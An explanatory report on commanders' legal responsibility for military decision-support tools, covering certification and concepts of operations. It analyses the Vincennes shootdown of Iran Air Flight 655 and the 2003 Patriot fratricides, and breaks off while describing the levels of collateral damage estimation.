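# Military AI decision tools: commanders' responsibility, concepts of operations and certification

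## What commanders answer for, and what certification shows

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to produce assessments, recommendations or options for a person who then decides. Armed forces use such systems to sift sensor data, pick out possible targets, estimate the harm a strike would do to civilians and compare plans. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that watches over the law of armed conflict, commissioned a study of them from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel and added its own observations. According to the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, speed is a prominent military motive for using these systems, which by some estimates could cut a target search from hours to minutes, or from minutes to seconds.

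A commander, or someone acting on a commander's authority, usually makes the decision, and the commander answers for the result. In the ICRC's view, software does not change this, because nobody can transfer responsibility for a legal judgement to a computer program. The Pentagon takes a similar position in public. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April without publishing it, and the new text describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that the department's technology "ensures commanders remain in charge of every decision".

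A commander can be in charge of a decision and still have no way to judge the advice behind it. Two kinds of document may help. A concept of operations describes how a force or system will work towards an aim, including the conditions it assumes. A certificate is an authorised body's formal statement that a system, person or unit meets set requirements. How much either document helps depends on what the commander has to answer for, and to whom.

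### Four kinds of responsibility

People call commanders "responsible" in several senses, often without distinguishing them. An armed service can end a commander's career over something the unit did. A court can convict a commander for giving a criminal order or for failing to stop crimes by subordinates. Separately, the state may owe compensation.

Military accountability, the answer a commander owes to his or her own superiors, is the broadest of these. NDU Press (2017) defines command as the lawful authority over subordinates that comes with rank or assignment, and this authority carries an obligation to answer for everything the unit does or fails to do. W. Hays Parks, in a study on the Battle of Manila site, gave examples of what this covers: food, clothing and pay, morale and discipline, tactical training, coordination with neighbouring units, and accomplishing the mission within the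 laws of war. Corn (2014), in *Contemplating the true nature of the notion of “responsibility” in responsible command*, explains that all this falls on one person because other leaders in the unit contribute only under the direction and priorities that the commander sets.

The penalties are relief from command, a reprimand or a lost promotion. A superior can impose them without proving a crime, and loss of confidence is generally enough to relieve a commander. So a commander may lose the post over a strike in which everybody acted honestly on a wrong recommendation. For victims, the weakness of this arrangement is that the superior may also decide to do nothing.

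Criminal liability for the commander's own orders is much narrower. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, a person who orders, solicits or induces a crime is liable if someone then commits or attempts it. Under Article 30, the accused must also have acted with intent and knowledge, unless the Statute provides otherwise. Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes liability only if it negates the required mental element.

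Suppose a system labels a house as an enemy command post. The commander believes the label and orders a strike, but a family is inside. The commander meant to hit the house but did not know it was a civilian home, so a conviction for intentionally attacking civilians is unlikely, even if the commander was careless. A commander who knew the label was false has no such defence. Lawyers disagree about cases where a commander saw a serious risk of error and went ahead. Under Article 33, a superior's order excuses the crew that fired only if they had a legal obligation to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

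In law, command responsibility is the criminal liability of a superior who knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A Vietnam-era US legal text on the Digital History site distinguishes this from liability for orders. It holds a commander directly responsible for acts that troops commit on his order. He is also responsible if reports or other information showed him, or should have shown him, that his troops had committed a war crime or were on the point of doing so, and he did not take reasonable action to enforce the law or punish the offenders.

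The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Under the second paragraph of the ICRC's *Article 86* (1977), a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors who knew of it, or who held information from which they should have concluded, as things stood at the time, that the subordinate was committing it or was going to, and who did not do everything feasible within their power to prevent or repress it. Article 87 contains the duties that go with this. States must require commanders:

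- to prevent breaches by the forces under their command and by other persons under their control and, where necessary, to suppress and report them;
- to make sure, in keeping with their level of responsibility, that their troops know their obligations under the Conventions and the Protocol;
- to take the steps needed to stop a breach they know is coming, and to start disciplinary or penal action, where appropriate, against those who commit one.

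Peacetime training serves the duty to make sure that troops know the law. A commentary in Military Times (2025) criticised a US Army decision to make law-of-war training optional, arguing that signalling that compliance is optional is inconsistent with the responsibility of command. Corn makes the underlying point more fully. The Hague rules of 1899 and 1907 already made "responsible command" a condition of lawful combatant status, and on his reading a unit that obeys orders and wins fights but has not learned to stay within the law does not meet that condition.

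Article 28(a) of the Rome Statute turns the superior's failure into a ground of criminal liability. Broken into elements, much as the Case Matrix Network's *International Criminal Law Guidelines* set them out, the prosecution must prove that:

1. forces committed a crime within the Court's jurisdiction;
2. the accused was a military commander or effectively acted as one;
3. the accused had effective command and control, or effective authority and control, over those forces;
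4. the crime was a result of the accused's failure to exercise control properly over them;
5. the accused knew that the forces were committing such crimes or were about to, or "should have known" it in the circumstances of the time;
6. the accused did not take every necessary and reasonable step in his or her power to prevent the crimes, to repress them, or to refer them to the competent authorities for investigation and prosecution.

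Article 28(b) makes it harder to hold other superiors responsible, such as a minister or the civilian head of an agency. The superior must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, and the crimes must concern activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control.

Article 28's requirement that the forces committed a crime matters a good deal when software is involved. A program cannot commit a crime, and an operator who honestly believed a false target report probably has not committed one either. If nobody under the commander committed a crime, Article 28 does not apply, however badly the tool performed. The knowledge requirement also matters, and the two treaties differ on it. On the usual reading, Article 86 covers a commander who had the information but failed to draw the conclusion, while "should have known" in Article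 28 can also cover a commander who never asked.

A state can be responsible for an attack, and owe compensation for it, even if no court could convict any individual. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to the conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". Under Article 25(4) of the Rome Statute, the outcome of individual prosecutions does not affect that responsibility. The state owes compensation for civilian deaths only if the attack breached a rule. When an attack hits the wrong people by mistake, the rule at issue is very often the duty to take precautions.

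### Precautions in attack and the reasonable commander

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I opens with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must then:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and is neither civilian nor under special protection;
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, so as to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians;
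- refrain from any attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian harm out of proportion to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

Even after deciding to attack, the attacking force must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. It must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. If several targets would yield a similar military advantage, it must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

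Queguiner, in a commentary on the article, treats the word "feasible" as the limit on the whole list of precautions. The ICRC acknowledges in its casebook that the word remains controversial in practice, and counts the importance and urgency of destroying the target among the considerations that affect what is feasible. A staff with a night to plan tomorrow's strikes can reasonably do far more checking than a battery under fire, which has only seconds.

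Courts and military lawyers judge these decisions by the standard of the reasonable commander, meaning what a competent commander would have decided with the information available at the time. The standard goes back at least to the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who laid waste to northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have judged the destruction necessary from the situation as it appeared to him. Later courts have also required commanders to make reasonable use of the information they have. In the Galić case of 2003, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person who did so would have expected.

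The "reasonable use" requirement brings decision-support software under the rule. The ICRC accepts that such tools may help, since commanders must already weigh information from all available sources. But it warns that relying on a single system's output alone to decide whether something is a lawful target is unlikely to satisfy the obligation. For software to support a lawful decision, the user needs some way to assess what it can and cannot do in the specific circumstances, and enough time to disagree with its output.

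One known obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The ICRC notes that the risk is greater when the output matches what the user already expected. It is also concerned about systems that combine several analyses into one recommendation. People used to make a judgement at each step, but the user of such a system may only be able to judge whether to trust it.

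### Which of these rules bind the United States

The United States is a party to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and to the Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare. It signed Additional Protocol I in 1977 and the Rome Statute in 2000 but ratified neither, and in 2002 it notified the United Nations that it did not intend to join the Court. As treaty law, then, Articles 57, 86, 87 and 28 do not bind it. (The Court can still claim jurisdiction over Americans for crimes on the territory of a member state, a claim that US governments have rejected.)

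Customary international law, the rules that states follow in practice and accept as law, fills part of the gap. *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual*, from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, counts it among the important sources of binding rules in armed conflict. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation with a legal programme, notes that the central duties of precaution also appear as Rule 15 of the ICRC's study of customary law. The United States has disputed parts of that study's method, but its own Law of War Manual includes a duty to take feasible precautions.

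The manual's 2015 edition, quoted in Kastenberg's *Command Responsibility in the Twenty First Century* (2017), also requires commanders to take "necessary and reasonable measures" to ensure that their subordinates do not violate the law of war. In July 2023 the Department of Defense revised the manual's guidance on targeting to describe a legal duty to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. According to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, the changes are in section 5.4.3, on assessing information, and a new section 5.5.3, on feasible precautions to verify targets. Another Lieber Institute commentary approves of the requirement that commanders decide in good faith based on the information they have. Under the manual, a commander who does so and takes the feasible precautions may attack despite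 some doubt. The manual gives the department's view of the law, which a court need not share.

American criminal law applies directly to orders. In March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, said that US forces attacking Iran would give "no quarter", a military term for killing enemies who surrender. Alaska Native News' *‘No Quarter’ Declaration by Pete Hegseth ‘Constitutes a War Crime’* quotes a hypothetical legal memorandum by Daniel Maurer, a retired Army lawyer. Maurer warned that the statement might expose Hegseth to liability under the federal war crimes statute, and anyone who carried it out to prosecution under that statute and the Uniform Code of Military Justice.

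Failure to control subordinates is harder to prosecute because the Uniform Code has no general counterpart to Article 28, so prosecutors have to rely on offences such as dereliction of duty. In a 2007 article that Corn cites, Victor Hansen argued that the United States should adopt a standard of command responsibility for its own forces.

### Commander's intent and the two concepts of operations

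In current US joint doctrine, commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, which subordinates follow when the plan no longer fits. For example, if an order reads "hold the eastern bridge until Friday" and the intent is to let civilians leave the city, a lieutenant who finds the bridge destroyed knows to look for another crossing, which the lieutenant could not have inferred from the order alone.

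"Concept of operations" (CONOPS) has two meanings that are easy to confuse because soldiers and engineers work on the same projects. For a commander, it is the part of a plan that explains what the force will do with its resources, and in what order, to reach the aim. A staff writes it for one operation, sometimes overnight. For a systems engineer, it describes, from the user's point of view, how people will use a system: who will operate it, with what data, where, and alongside what other equipment. Engineers and future users usually write this description years before the system is used in combat, and designers and testers work from it.

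Testers can test a tool only for the use described to them. If the engineers' concept of operations assumes that an analyst has ten minutes for each target and a fresh satellite image, the test results apply only to those conditions. They do not cover a commander's plan that allows thirty seconds and a month-old image, even if that plan is sound in other respects. A staff may not notice the difference because both documents are called a "concept of operations".

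### Verification, validation, accreditation and certification

For example, a transport squadron might use a program that recommends where each pallet should go in an aircraft's hold. Placement matters because an aircraft with too much weight at the back can pitch up on take-off and stall. The loadmaster, the crew member in charge of cargo, reviews the recommendation and decides where the pallets go.

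Verification means checking that a system was built to its specification. For an aircraft-loading program, engineers confirm that it adds up weights and distances by the specified formula and rejects any load above the specified limit. Validation means checking that the system does what its users need in the conditions of use. This requires loading real pallets on a real airfield and seeing whether the aircraft balances. A program can pass verification and fail validation. If its specification assumes that the weight on every label is correct, but soldiers in the field estimate the weights by eye, the program can do the arithmetic correctly and still leave the aircraft out of balance.

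Accreditation is an official decision that a model or tool is acceptable for a stated purpose. A responsible officer might accredit a program for planning pallet loads on one type of aircraft, but this would not show that it is acceptable for armoured vehicles or another aircraft. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that set requirements have been met. The terms overlap in practice, and American defence usage has treated the accreditation of a simulation as a kind of certification. In either case, it is useful for a commander to know which purpose and requirements the approval covers.

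A certificate's meaning also depends on what the body has certified. A certificate for the loading program covers only the program. The loadmaster's qualification shows that one person has passed the training and can use the program, and ideally can also spot an absurd answer. A squadron's certification shows that its planners, loaders and crews can do the job together at the required pace. A qualified loadmaster cannot make up for an undiscovered error in the formula, and a sound program gives little protection if the squadron skips the weighing.

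A system's operating envelope is the set of places, times, tasks, inputs and conditions for which it has been shown to work. The loading program's envelope is fairly easy to write down, because a rule-based program always gives the same output for the same input. This is harder for a machine-learning system, which builds its own model from training data and matches new data against it by probability. The ICRC observes that these systems are more prone to fail in unpredictable ways, including ways that testers cannot anticipate, and that an enemy who behaves deceptively can quickly make the training data obsolete. It is also hard to be sure that the test data resemble what the system will meet in use. A machine-learning system's test score is therefore evidence about inputs like those in the test, and somebody has to argue that the battlefield is similar enough. One way to set out that argument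 is an assurance case, which is a structured argument linking evidence about a system to the claim that it is acceptable for a stated use.

The concept of operations states the conditions of use, the certificate holds only inside those conditions, and the commander answers for keeping the unit inside them. Suppose the squadron commander, short of time, has the loadmaster use the pallet program for armoured vehicles, and the aircraft crashes. The accreditation is no defence, because it never covered vehicles. A superior has obvious grounds to relieve the commander, and an investigator asking what a reasonable commander would have known can point to a written limit. If the limit was never written down, or never reached the squadron, the commander's position is much stronger, and the investigator will turn to whoever approved the program and sent it out without one.

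## Aegis and Patriot: commanders' settings in automated air defence

Air defence crews were among the first military personnel to share targeting decisions with computers, because an incoming missile may leave them less than a minute to react. Aegis is a US Navy combat system that links a ship's radar, computers, displays and missiles. Patriot is a US Army system that does similar work on land, with a radar and launchers on trucks. Neither used machine learning in the period covered here. Both followed rules that people had written in advance, so commanders made some of their most important decisions days or months before an attack.

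In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, one British and one American, and killed three airmen.

### How a captain sets doctrine statements

An Aegis ship follows each object in the air or on the sea as a numbered "track". The computers record its position, course, speed and altitude, and assign it an identity such as "friend" or "unknown". A doctrine statement is an if-then rule about tracks. The captain approves the statements and decides which to switch on. Some only handle information, for example by labelling a track or alerting an operator. Under others, the system may fire at a matching track by itself, or prepare the shot and wait for a person's consent, depending on the captain's settings.

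The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) lists the statements active on Vincennes that day. One made the system query tracks once a minute by IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a radio exchange in which an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Two more were set to alert an operator to inbound aircraft, at 45 to 55 miles and again at 15 to 30 miles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry into the airliner's loss, found that no track set off an alert during the engagement. The airliner flew inbound through both bands, so either the rules had further conditions or something else kept them from working.

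Another statement, HIFASTTHR (apparently for "high, fast threat"), labelled a track "assumed enemy" if its identity was unknown, its range was at least 30 miles, its altitude was at least 55,000 feet and its speed was between 1,150 and 2,200 knots. Censors blacked out the upper limits for range and altitude. Whoever wrote the statement assumed that nothing harmless flew that high and that fast. This was nearly true in 1988, though Concorde, the supersonic airliner, cruised at about 1,150 knots, the rule's minimum speed, and as high as 60,000 feet.

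A statement that controls weapons needs more conditions. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the Navy had good reason to send an Aegis cruiser to the Gulf because of the Silkworm, an anti-ship missile that Iran could fire from its coast at a few minutes' notice. A captain worried about Silkworms might set a rule like the one below, which uses invented numbers.

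| Condition | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|
| IF the track lies between north-west and north-east of the ship | The missile will come from the Iranian coast, and friendly aircraft will not |
| AND it is within 20 miles and heading for the ship | The enemy is aiming at this ship and not at a neighbour |
| AND it is below 1,000 feet | Silkworms fly low, and airliners do so only near an airport |
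| AND it is faster than 450 knots | The enemy will not attack with a slow aircraft |
| AND it gives no friendly IFF reply | Every friendly aircraft has a working transponder, and the ship has the right codes |
| THEN fire without waiting for consent | A crew would not have time to check |

If any condition is not met, the system waits for a person. The captain can narrow the rule to make it safer for bystanders, but it will then miss more attackers. This rule would already miss a suicide pilot in a light aircraft, the kind of attack that the Navy's orders for the Gulf described as the most serious threat.

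The Iranian airliner would have matched neither HIFASTTHR nor the invented rule, because it was flying at about 380 knots and 12,000 feet. The captain of Vincennes had signed standing orders in January 1988 that reserved the decision to fire missiles for himself and his tactical action officer. The ship's one working close-in gun, a last defence against missiles, was in automatic mode but had "hold fire" on.

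### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Her captain, Will Rogers, had reasons to expect an air attack as well. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had attacked the frigate USS Stark, and the Navy had responded by telling its commanders in the Gulf they need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. Intelligence officers had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used.

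Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai 27 minutes late, and the ship's radar picked it up at a range of 47 miles. An operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy" before anyone had looked at its height, speed or transponder. He was following the regional task force's orders, in which a commander had applied that label to every track originating in Iran.

The airliner's transponder was sending code 6760 in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use. But an operator on Vincennes read code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode, and the ship's intelligence linked that code to Iranian F-14s. To read a code, the operator had to set his indicator to the aircraft's distance, and the setting did not change as the aircraft moved. Fogarty found that the operator had left it on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. The Mode II code may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground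 there, since the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far.

The operator announced an F-14. One officer jumped up and said that the track might be a commercial airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, but he held fire at that range because the ship had detected no fighter radar. The crew sent repeated radio warnings and got no answer. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began to call out that it was descending. Rogers turned the firing key some 20 to 30 seconds later. Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship.

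Navy engineers afterwards recovered the ship's data tapes and compared them with the crew's statements:

| | Data on the ship's tapes | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Mode III, code 6760, from take-off to impact | Mode II, code 1100 |
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, above 12,000 feet at firing | Descending, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
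| Course | Inside the 20-mile-wide airway, some three miles off its centre | Veering into an attack position |

Several men remembered the figure of 7,800 feet. The airliner passed through that height about half a minute after the missiles struck, as it fell into the sea.

Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the crew thought a climbing aircraft was descending. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which the petty officer, once sure that he was watching an F-14 attack, unconsciously distorted new information to fit that belief. Fogarty also considered simpler explanations, such as the petty officer reading out ranges that others mistook for altitudes. The senior air-defence officer beside Rogers passed the report on without checking it, though his console would have shown the aircraft climbing. He told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything,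 because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

The displays made the mistake easier because the four large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched could not show altitude in real time. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, an officer had to look down at a small read-out and compare the current altitude with the last one he remembered.

### The Navy's verdict and its critics

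Fogarty judged that Aegis had worked excellently, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had used the system as his only source of tactical information. *Time* had already reported this from leaks, in an article titled *Blaming Men Not Machines*. But Fogarty did not find the men legally at fault. Rogers decided to fire three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft. In Fogarty's opinion, he acted prudently on what he had heard, and no American had been negligent.

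The senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought that it "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the track would have remained an assumed enemy that was closing on the ship and ignoring warnings. If Crowe was right, the order about tracks from Iran, which Crist had corrected, did more harm than the misread code.

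The inquiry also touched on Rogers's certification of all his officers as qualified for their posts. On the voyage to the Gulf, Rogers moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him, which left the ship's own air-defence desk to an officer whom Crist called inexperienced and "qualified only through on the job training". During the engagement this officer repeatedly pressed "engage" when the system was prompting him to choose a weapon, and a colleague asked more than twenty times for a radar assignment that the officer had not yet authorised. Crist thought the reassignment removed a second check on the reports reaching Rogers.

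The crew had also trained for a different problem. In an exercise near the Philippines in May, they had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft among other traffic, and did so mainly with Mode IV, an encrypted IFF signal that only friendly forces send. Neither enemy aircraft nor airliners send it, so it cannot tell them apart. Fogarty recommended that future exercises include drones flying like commercial flights.

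Crist gave one officer, Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, an administrative censure, the mildest kind of formal criticism. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the Pentagon faulted Lustig for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. Crowe objected that the conduct was not culpable, and that a letter meant as private advice could not serve its purpose amid such publicity. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the censure withdrawn. Rogers kept his command until 1989, and the Navy later awarded him the Legion of Merit for his time in charge of the ship. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families in a settlement with Iran, without admitting legal liability.

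Public distrust of the official account started with Crowe's first press briefing. He said the aircraft was diving, outside its corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared his statements with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted him on each point.

A more damaging criticism concerned the ship's position. Fogarty found that Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters during the gunboat fight, but the public version of his report, released by the US Department of Defense in August 1988, has a blank in place of that finding. Newsweek's 1992 investigation *Sea of Lies* made the omission a central charge, and Crowe then acknowledged that the ship had been in Iranian waters. This does not change what Rogers believed about the aircraft, but it affects how far he can be seen as a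 captain overtaken by danger, since his ship had gone towards the gunboats. David Carlson, who commanded the frigate USS Sides nearby, wrote in the naval magazine Proceedings in 1989 that Vincennes had been too aggressive for weeks. On the day, Carlson had judged the same aircraft no threat to his own ship, and two of his crew took it for an airliner.

Fogarty was also an insider. He was director of policy and plans at Central Command, which ran operations in the Gulf, and he reported to its commander. He recommended no change to the rules of engagement, but he criticised the warnings American ships were sending, because a pilot who heard one could not tell which aircraft the ship meant.

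By the standard of the reasonable commander, the inquiry's main weakness is its narrow view of the information available. It judged Rogers by what his officers told him, although the correct altitude was in the ship's computers and on a console next to him. The duty to make reasonable use of information does not obviously end with what people report. Rogers was fighting a surface battle and had little time to look. His air-defence officer had only to manage air defence and answer a radio, and the case for holding that officer to account was stronger than its outcome suggests.

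### The Patriot losses of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The Patriot crew had seen a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired in self-defence.

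The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which contains the British board of inquiry's findings, attributes the jet's misclassification as an anti-radiation missile to Patriot's classification rules. Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its programmers had based the profile for anti-radiation missiles on the many types in use around the world, so the limits were very wide and a jet coming down to land fell within them. The board thought the limits should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, uses the case to teach that automatic systems work within the parameters they are given.

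An IFF reply in Mode 4, the encrypted mode, would have prevented the classification. The Tornado's transponder had passed a ground test before engine start, but the board concluded that it later developed a fault, probably in its power supply. Some faults of this kind gave no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into this battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery and did not have a full picture of the aircraft around them.

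The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board described them as "fully trained", but on generic threats, with little practice in recognising false alarms. FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, describes them as newly trained and says they were watching up to 50 tracks. The unit had shot down an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before, which is unlikely to have made them more sceptical. According to the board, a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the system would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

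The American and British inquiries explained the shootdown differently. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), published by DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among eight contributory factors because they were too weak to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft in supposed self-defence. It also criticised the approach routes, which planners had drawn without regard to where the Patriots stood. The board recommended changes and blamed no individual. The crew had killed two allies while following its instructions, and the inquiries left responsibility with a system of instructions that many people had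 written.

Eleven days later a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. The pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and died instantly, The Register (2004) reports. This time the system had misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile.

In a January 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon on technology, found that the way crews operated the system was poorly suited to the 2003 Iraq war. The Army had developed a largely automatic procedure for heavy missile attacks, in which a pause to check could be fatal. In 2003, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The Iraqi air force stayed on the ground, so nearly every aircraft on a Patriot screen was friendly.

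With so much friendly traffic, even a very small error rate is dangerous. If Patriot radars classified friendly aircraft three million times during a campaign, and one classification in a million wrongly led to a launch, the expected number of launches at friendly aircraft would be three. A test of ten thousand such classifications would probably find no errors. The Board also criticised the poor performance of IFF and the weak links between Patriot units and other air-defence forces. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require different software, displays and training.

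The original concept of operations thus relied on three assumptions that did not hold: that the enemy would attack in large numbers, that batteries would share one air picture, and that friendly aircraft would identify themselves. Somebody could have checked the second assumption on 22 March by asking whether the battery's communications equipment had arrived.

### What certified Patriot crews could supervise

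John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since its early years. After the 2003 losses, the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked him why operators had trusted the machine so uncritically. Hawley explained his answer in full in *Patriot Wars*, which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published in 2017.

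He argued that automation had changed the operators' job, but the Army had not changed how it prepared them. Operators now supervised a computer that identified tracks, which they had previously done themselves. They had to monitor it through long periods when it was right and notice within seconds the rare times it was wrong. People are bad at this kind of monitoring. Supervising also takes more expertise than the old job, because the operator has to know how the computer reaches its answer and what could mislead it.

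The Army, by contrast, had Patriot crews rehearse set drills until they could do them quickly, and certification tested the same drills. A certified crew could therefore set up the system, follow the engagement sequence and fire in time, but certification was poor evidence that the crew could catch a wrong classification, because the drills seldom included one. The Army also tended to put junior people in the key positions and move them on before they had gained much experience. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, regardless of the manual's rules on human control.

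His remedy was longer and more demanding training, including ambiguous situations in which the right answer is to doubt what the screen shows. This is expensive, and commanders also face a trade-off, because a crew that has learned to hesitate will sometimes hesitate over a real missile.

### What a certificate could have told either commander

The Vincennes crew misread correct data from Aegis, while the Patriot crew in Kuwait believed an incorrect classification. A general instruction to trust the computer would have helped Flight 655 but not the Tornado, and an instruction to distrust it would have done the reverse. A certificate saying only that the system was "safe and reliable" would therefore have been useless to both commanders, who needed to know which outputs to rely on and in what conditions.

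For Aegis, most of this information came out in the inquiry. A certificate for use in the Gulf could have told Rogers in advance that:

- the system's figures for position, course, speed and altitude were accurate;
- it could not identify the type of an aircraft, and its radar operators could not tell a large one from a small one;
- the large screens did not show altitude, so somebody had to check a console before acting on a report of a climb or descent;
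- an IFF code on the operator's indicator could belong to another aircraft if he had not moved the range setting;
- the Navy had designed its methods for sorting unknown aircraft mainly for the open ocean, and close to a busy airport its weapons could outrun them.

Rogers probably knew some of this already, and he could not have read the certificate during the engagement. It would have been useful on the voyage out, when he was rearranging his air-defence team. A captain who knew that altitude was the system's most reliable clue and also the hardest to see might have assigned one person solely to watch it. His superiors could have used the certificate too, because an order to presume that every aircraft from Iran was hostile relied heavily on identification, which Aegis could not do.

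The corresponding page for Patriot would have stated that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to include a descending jet, and that an aircraft with a broken transponder could look like an enemy. It would also have listed codes for both IFF modes and a data link to battalion as requirements for relying on the battery's classifications. The battery in Kuwait lacked the Mode 1 codes and its own data link, so it would have been outside its operating envelope before the Tornado took off.

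The junior officer at the screen could do little about that in one minute, with a missile apparently on its way. The commanders who sent the battery into action without its equipment had more time and options. They could have waited for the equipment, moved the approach route, or forbidden the crew to fire at an anti-radiation missile that no other unit had confirmed, and accepted the added risk to the battery. A written list of conditions would have made the commanders responsible for that choice, and made it harder for a later inquiry to conclude only that the crew had followed procedure.

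## Collateral damage estimation: an accredited tool with certified analysts

Planners of American air and artillery strikes use the collateral damage estimation methodology, a set of tables, rules and worksheets for predicting how a strike would affect the people and buildings around a target. This decision tool involves no AI, and an analyst can work through it by hand or with software. It comes with written conditions. A technical body accredits the weapons data, schools qualify the analysts, and the analysts' commands certify them. The resulting estimate helps determine how senior the officer who approves the strike must be.

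The rules are in instruction 3160.01 from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officer in the US armed forces. The Pentagon released the first edition, dated February 2009, on 13 May 2011, according to *No-Strike and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2011), an entry in the database of the ACLU, a civil liberties group. The newest public edition is 3160.01B, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), available in the Pentagon's freedom-of-information reading room. Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, reports that commands now use 3160.01C, which is classified, so some of the 2015 rules may be out of date.

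### The five levels of analysis

The analyst draws a circle around the target and looks for civilian buildings and gathering places inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis usually stops. Otherwise it is "high", and the analyst moves to the next level, where tighter limits on the weapon usually allow a smaller circle.

The circle's radius combines the reach of the weapon's effects with an allowance for missing. Suppose 90 percent of bombs of a certain type land within 6 metres of the aimpoint, and the target's true position is within 8 metres of its stated coordinates 90 percent of the time. The combined error is √(6² + 8²) = 10 metres.

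1. **Level 1, initial analysis.** The analyst confirms that somebody has positively identified the target and that the rules of engagement permit an attack on it. Without both, the process stops. The analyst then outlines the target, checks whether civilians also use it, and looks for hazards such as toxic chemicals. The circle is large enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory.
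2. **Level 2, guided weapons.** The planners rule out unguided weapons, and the analyst uses the largest radius for guided ones.
3. **Level 3, warhead and fuse.** The analyst looks up one particular warhead. A delay fuse lets a bomb bury itself or enter the target building before it explodes, so that earth or walls absorb most of the fragments.
4. **Level 4, nearby buildings.** The analyst assumes that civilians are indoors and asks whether the blast would damage the buildings around them, which depends on how they are built. Most bombs must now explode underground or inside the target.
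5. **Level 5, casualties.** The analyst estimates how many civilians the strike would injure or kill.

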